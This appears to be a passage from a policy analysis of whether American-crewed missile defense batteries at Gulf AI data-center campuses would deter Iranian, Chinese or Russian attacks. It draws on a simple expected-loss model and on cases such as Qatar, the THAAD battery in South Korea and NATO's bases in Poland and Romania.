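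### How long the crew would stay

On the figures in the first table, a rival in no hurry would do much better to wait until the patron withdraws its battery. Attacking while the patron's troops are there gains the rival 40 for an expected loss of 60, while the same strike after they leave gains it 100 for an expected loss of 30. Developers expect to use a campus like this for many years, but the United States withdrew the Patriots guarding Saudi oil facilities about eight months after the attack on Abqaiq.

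Waiting for the crews to leave is less attractive to Iran if it wants to retaliate for an American attack, because Washington chooses when to attack. The patron can also make waiting pointless by rotating crews without a gap, as NATO does at Rzeszów. Continuous rotation is much harder for the U.S. Army alone, which has 15 Patriot battalions and obligations in Asia.

### The American pledge to Qatar

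A written pledge can outlast a deployment and cover sites that have no battery. On September 29, 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha, President Trump signed an order making it American policy "to guarantee the security and territorial integrity" of Qatar against external attack (*Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, Federal Register, October 6, 2025). Under the order, the United States regards an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as "a threat to the peace and security of the United States." NATO's Article 5 goes further by treating an attack on one ally as an attack on all.

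After such an attack, the United States "shall take all lawful and appropriate measures," which can be diplomatic, economic or, if necessary, military. The Pentagon must also keep joint plans with Qatar for a rapid response. The order does not define critical infrastructure. A gas export plant clearly qualifies and a large data center probably would, but Washington could dispute that after an attack.

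The order has little legal force. Under its final section, neither Qatar nor anyone else can enforce it against the United States in court. RANE's *Trump's Security Guarantees for Qatar Unlikely to Offer Enough Reassurance* (2025), by a consultancy, contrasts the order with a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and stays in force from one president to the next. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country, but easy for the next president to reverse. A president who wants to keep using Al Udeid would have good reason to leave the guarantee in place. The more serious doubt is what that president would do in a crisis. The Algemeiner's *Trump Order Pledges US Will Defend Qatar in Event of Attack* notes that it is unclear what would compel the United States to keep the promise.

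In March 2026 Iran attacked the kind of site the order covers. Israel had bombed South Pars, the Iranian side of a gas field shared with Qatar, on March 18. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at energy facilities in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. They did extensive damage at Ras Laffan, home to the world's largest liquefied natural gas export plant, according to The Straits Times' *Trump rules out further attacks by Israel*. Qatar gave Iran's military and security attachés 24 hours to leave.

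Trump wrote that neither the United States nor Qatar had taken part in the Israeli strike, and that Israel would not attack South Pars unless Iran attacked Qatar again. If Iran did, he said, the United States would "massively blow up the entirety of the South Pars Gas Field." ARY News' *Trump vows to destroy Iran gas field if Qatar plant hit again* (2026), an AFP report, describes this as a demand that Iran stop hitting Qatari energy sites.

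The written pledge did not prevent the attack, but this is weak evidence against such pledges in peacetime, because American aircraft were already bombing Iran and the order could hardly make Tehran expect much worse. Trump responded to the damage by restraining Israel and threatening to retaliate next time, and both fit the phrase "appropriate measures." His threat was also far more specific than the order, since he told Iran what it would lose. He did not need an executive order to make that threat, and he could make a similar one over a data center in the Emirates, which had no comparable guarantee when he signed Qatar's.

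A written pledge would complement a crew because it applies even if nobody dies, which is when a crew adds least. Deaths among the crew would, in turn, make it harder for a president to interpret "appropriate" narrowly. In the earlier model, a pledge that raised p, the rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation, from 0.1 to 0.14 would deter the strike even if the host's own soldiers operated the battery.

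### Three attacks on one campus

Suppose that the United States is at peace with a rival that is considering an attack on the campus, and that an American crew with short-range interceptors lives there. As before, the chance of retaliation is 0.1 if no Americans die and 0.2 if some do, retaliation would cost the rival 300, and q is the chance that the attack kills soldiers from the crew. Let a be the chance that Washington concludes the rival was responsible and is willing to say so. The rival's expected loss is then

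a(30 + 30q).

If Emirati soldiers operate the same battery, the expected loss is 30a. The numbers below are invented and are based on the assumption that smaller attacks do less damage.

| | Missile salvo | A few drones of disputed origin | Cyberattack or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if nothing stops the attack, V | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Share that the battery prevents, d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gain that remains, (1 − d)V | 40 | 20 | 30 |
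| Chance that Washington blames the rival, a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance that American soldiers die, q | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected loss with an Emirati crew | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Expected loss with an American crew | 45 | 16.5 | 9 |
| Does the rival attack an Emirati-crewed site? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it attack an American-crewed site? | No | Yes | Yes |

The American crew deters only a missile salvo, because a rival can't plausibly deny firing dozens of ballistic missiles and some of them may land on the soldiers' quarters. But the rival would attack despite the crew if its missiles were accurate enough to bring the chance of hitting the soldiers (q) below one in three.

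A few drones are easier to disown. The Houthis claimed the Abqaiq attack that Washington blamed on Iran, and Trump said the drones over Poland might have been a mistake. The table gives the American crew almost no effect here, but it leaves out the crew's own radar tracks of the attack, which American officials would find harder to dismiss than evidence from the host. If the tracks raised a from 0.5 to 0.7, the rival's expected loss would be about 23, enough to deter the attack. But radar shows where a drone flew, which may not establish who launched it. An administration that did not want to retaliate could also keep the tracks secret.

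Interceptors can't stop hackers or saboteurs, who don't need to go near the crew either. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes data centers as attractive targets for sophisticated hackers backed by Iran, China and Russia. Krieg points out in UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables* that an attacker can also cut off a site's power, cooling or telecommunications. According to the same report, more than 90 percent of the data capacity between Europe and Asia runs under the Red Sea. Two cables near Jeddah were cut in September 2025, and nobody has established the cause. A missile crew in Abu Dhabi could not have protected those cables or identified a culprit. If Slack is right that tripwires divert rivals toward quieter methods, the crew might make sabotage more likely.

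### Iran's threats to the campus

All of these figures are based on peacetime conditions, but Iran has threatened to attack the campus. In April the Revolutionary Guards said they would hit Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, and illustrated the threat with photographs of the chief executives of partner companies. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told the state broadcaster that Iran would target US technology assets if it was attacked again (Press TV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). He set the same condition in November, according to Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026).

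The attack Iran describes would therefore come when the United States was already bombing Iran. As in the 2026 war, the crew could then add little to the threat of retaliation, so most of the protection would have to come from the battery's interceptors.

Iranian officials are in effect using the threat of an attack on the campus as leverage over Washington. Rezaei told CNN that the heart of the American economy was now within Iran's reach, and he predicted the greatest economic crisis of the century if Iran attacked it. Experts interviewed by CNN doubted this and thought the Gulf states might suffer considerable financial damage instead, according to IBTimes UK. If a battery made the campus safe, Iran would lose some of this leverage. It might then see the American crew more as preparation for a new attack on Iran than as a commitment to defend the Emirates. It could see the batteries at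 the Saudi and Qatari energy sites the same way.

Tehran Times commented on the redesign of the campus in September, describing Abu Dhabi as having traded its sovereignty for American hardware and military promises. It claims that "no Western air defense shield can protect" what the Emirates builds beside American bases. The article is propaganda, probably aimed partly at Gulf investors. Still, it presents American troops as a reason to attack and dismisses the interceptors, without discussing what would happen if Iran killed their crews. Iranian state media have also followed the use of foreign crews in the Emirates. Press TV's *Israel confirms it deployed Iron Dome to UAE amid war on Iran* (2026) reported an Israeli minister's July confirmation of the deployment.

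Iran's actions are better evidence than its commentary of how it would read such a battery. Al-Monitor's *Iran attacks US targets despite Trump threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Iran attacked American military targets in Kuwait, Bahrain, Jordan, the Emirates and Iraqi Kurdistan, even though Trump was threatening more strikes. In June 2025, when it seems to have wanted the fighting to end, Iran warned the Americans before firing at Al Udeid. A crew at the campus might make Iran more careful in a crisis it hoped to contain, but would probably have little effect in a war like that of 2026.

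### China and the THAAD battery in South Korea

China's longest dispute over an American-crewed missile battery began with a North Korean nuclear test in January 2016. The following month, North Korea launched a satellite on a long-range rocket, and the same day Washington and Seoul announced formal talks about placing a THAAD battery in South Korea. In July they decided to deploy it. American soldiers would operate the battery, which both governments said would defend only against North Korea.

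Beijing objected mainly to the radar. South Korean officials put its range at 600 to 800 kilometers in the mode that guides THAAD's interceptors, enough to cover North Korea but little of China. Outside estimates run to about 2,000 kilometers in the early-warning mode, which uses the same hardware. Chinese officials and scholars feared that the radar could watch Chinese missiles early in flight and help American defenses tell real warheads from decoys. That would weaken China's nuclear deterrent, which was much smaller than the American one. The United States offered technical briefings, and critics of the Chinese position pointed out that the United States already had two such radars in Japan. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, was not persuaded, and compared the deployment to a sword dance performed at an ancient Chinese banquet as cover for killing one of the guests.

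China then punished South Korea economically. In February 2017 Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, agreed to give up a golf course for the battery. Within weeks Chinese authorities had closed most of Lotte's more than 100 supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety, and Lotte later left the supermarket business there. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea in March 2017. The number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. Hyundai and Kia's combined car sales in China fell by over a third that year. Beijing never admitted to imposing sanctions. South Korea's central bank estimated that the dispute took 0.4 percentage points off growth in 2017.

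The radar and the first launchers reached the golf course in April 2017, and four more launchers followed in September. In late October, South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that Seoul was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American regional missile defense network, and did not expect its cooperation with the United States and Japan to become a military alliance. China and South Korea agreed to repair relations soon afterward, at the end of the month, and the battery stayed in place.

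In this dispute Beijing talked far more about what the radar could detect than about its crew, which suggests that it may read such a unit as a capability more than a pledge. But the crew could add almost nothing to the American pledge, because South Korea already had a defense treaty with the United States and about 28,500 American troops. The deployment was also meant to deter North Korea, so China wasn't deciding whether to attack the site. And Beijing also wanted assurances about South Korea's place in the American alliance system, so it was worried about commitments too, though not specifically about a promise to avenge the crew.

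A THAAD battery beside a data center in South Korea or Japan would probably revive the argument about the radar. A Patriot battery would be less contentious because its radar has a much shorter range. Near Abu Dhabi, more than 2,000 kilometers from China, neither system would give the United States much information about Chinese missiles. Beijing has other reasons to dislike the Gulf campuses, since G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out Huawei equipment to get American chips, according to Responsible Statecraft. Lotte's losses might also make a technology company with Chinese customers or suppliers reluctant to provide land for a battery.

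China might react very differently to an American crew in Taiwan. The United States withdrew its forces from the island in 1979, when it recognized Beijing, and has since acknowledged no combat unit there. In August 2021 an American senator mistakenly posted that 30,000 American troops were in Taiwan. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded that if this were true China would use force to drive them out. The editorial treated American soldiers in Taiwan as grounds for war whatever equipment they had, though it was not a statement of government policy. An American battery beside a Taiwanese data center might therefore both convince Beijing that Washington was committed and give Beijing a reason to attack before more troops came.

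### Russia and NATO's missile defenses

Russian officials have often described American missile defense bases in Europe as targets. When Poland agreed to host American interceptors in August 2008, Deputy Chief of the General Staff General Anatoly Nogovitsyn said Poland was exposing itself to a strike. In 2016, after the United States opened a missile defense base in Romania, President Putin said Romanians there would learn what it meant to be in the crosshairs. In November 2024, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said a new American base at Redzikowo in Poland was on Russia's list of priority targets.

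Moscow claims that the missile defense bases in Romania and Poland threaten its nuclear forces and that their launchers could fire cruise missiles, which Washington denies. Americans operate both bases, and Russia has threatened them but attacked neither. The threats were meant partly to frighten the host states, so a country that put an American battery at a data center might receive similar ones. They also suggest that the presence of Americans does not keep a base off Moscow's target list, at least for a war with NATO.

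Patriots worry Moscow less. When the United States promised Ukraine a Patriot battery in December 2022, Putin called the system old and said Russia would find an antidote. He was talking about the missiles' capabilities, and Ukrainians were going to operate them. Russian statements about Western soldiers depend heavily on where those soldiers are. In September 2025 Putin said any foreign troops in Ukraine would be legitimate targets, much as Medvedev had said about Patriot crews in 2022.

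Russia would probably see a crew at a data center in Poland or Norway as a small addition to an alliance it already avoids fighting openly, but it would see the same crew at a data center in Ukraine as NATO's entry into the war. In either place, Russia could damage a substation or a cable and deny responsibility, as it has denied sabotage elsewhere in Europe.

### Why a rival might believe the signal, or dismiss it

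Rivals that did not want a wider war have taken care to avoid killing a patron's soldiers. Israel did not attack the completed SA-3 sites around Cairo in 1970 because they had Soviet crews, and Iran chose not to do most of the damage it could have done at Al Udeid. The United States retaliated heavily for its soldiers' deaths at Tower 22. If an American crew were stationed at a compute site, anyone attacking the site would be attacking Americans as well as foreign buildings.

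The site's value would also help deter Iran. If Tehran calls the campus the heart of the American economy, it can hardly be confident that Washington would ignore the loss of the site. Trump was ready to threaten Iran's largest gas field over a Qatari plant, so he might make a similar threat over a campus that OpenAI helps to run. Good interceptors could deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed, even if the crew's presence did not make retaliation likely.

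A skeptical rival would notice that Washington has good reasons to send the battery even if it does not intend to fight for the Emirates, since the interceptors would protect a $30 billion project and please an important partner. After Iran knocked out Amazon's data centers, Washington made no known public promise to retaliate for the next attack on one, so Iran could conclude that more interceptors are all Washington is prepared to offer. Iran might also expect Washington to move the battery if a crisis broke out in Asia.

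A rival could conclude that the United States would retaliate for the deaths of its crew but not for damage to the servers. Most of the evidence that the signal is credible concerns soldiers' deaths, while most of the evidence against it concerns damaged property. Such a rival would use accurate missiles, a few deniable drones or a saboteur to damage the servers without killing the crew. Washington could make this riskier by announcing that it would retaliate for an attack on the campus even if no American died, but it is not known to have said this about any data center.
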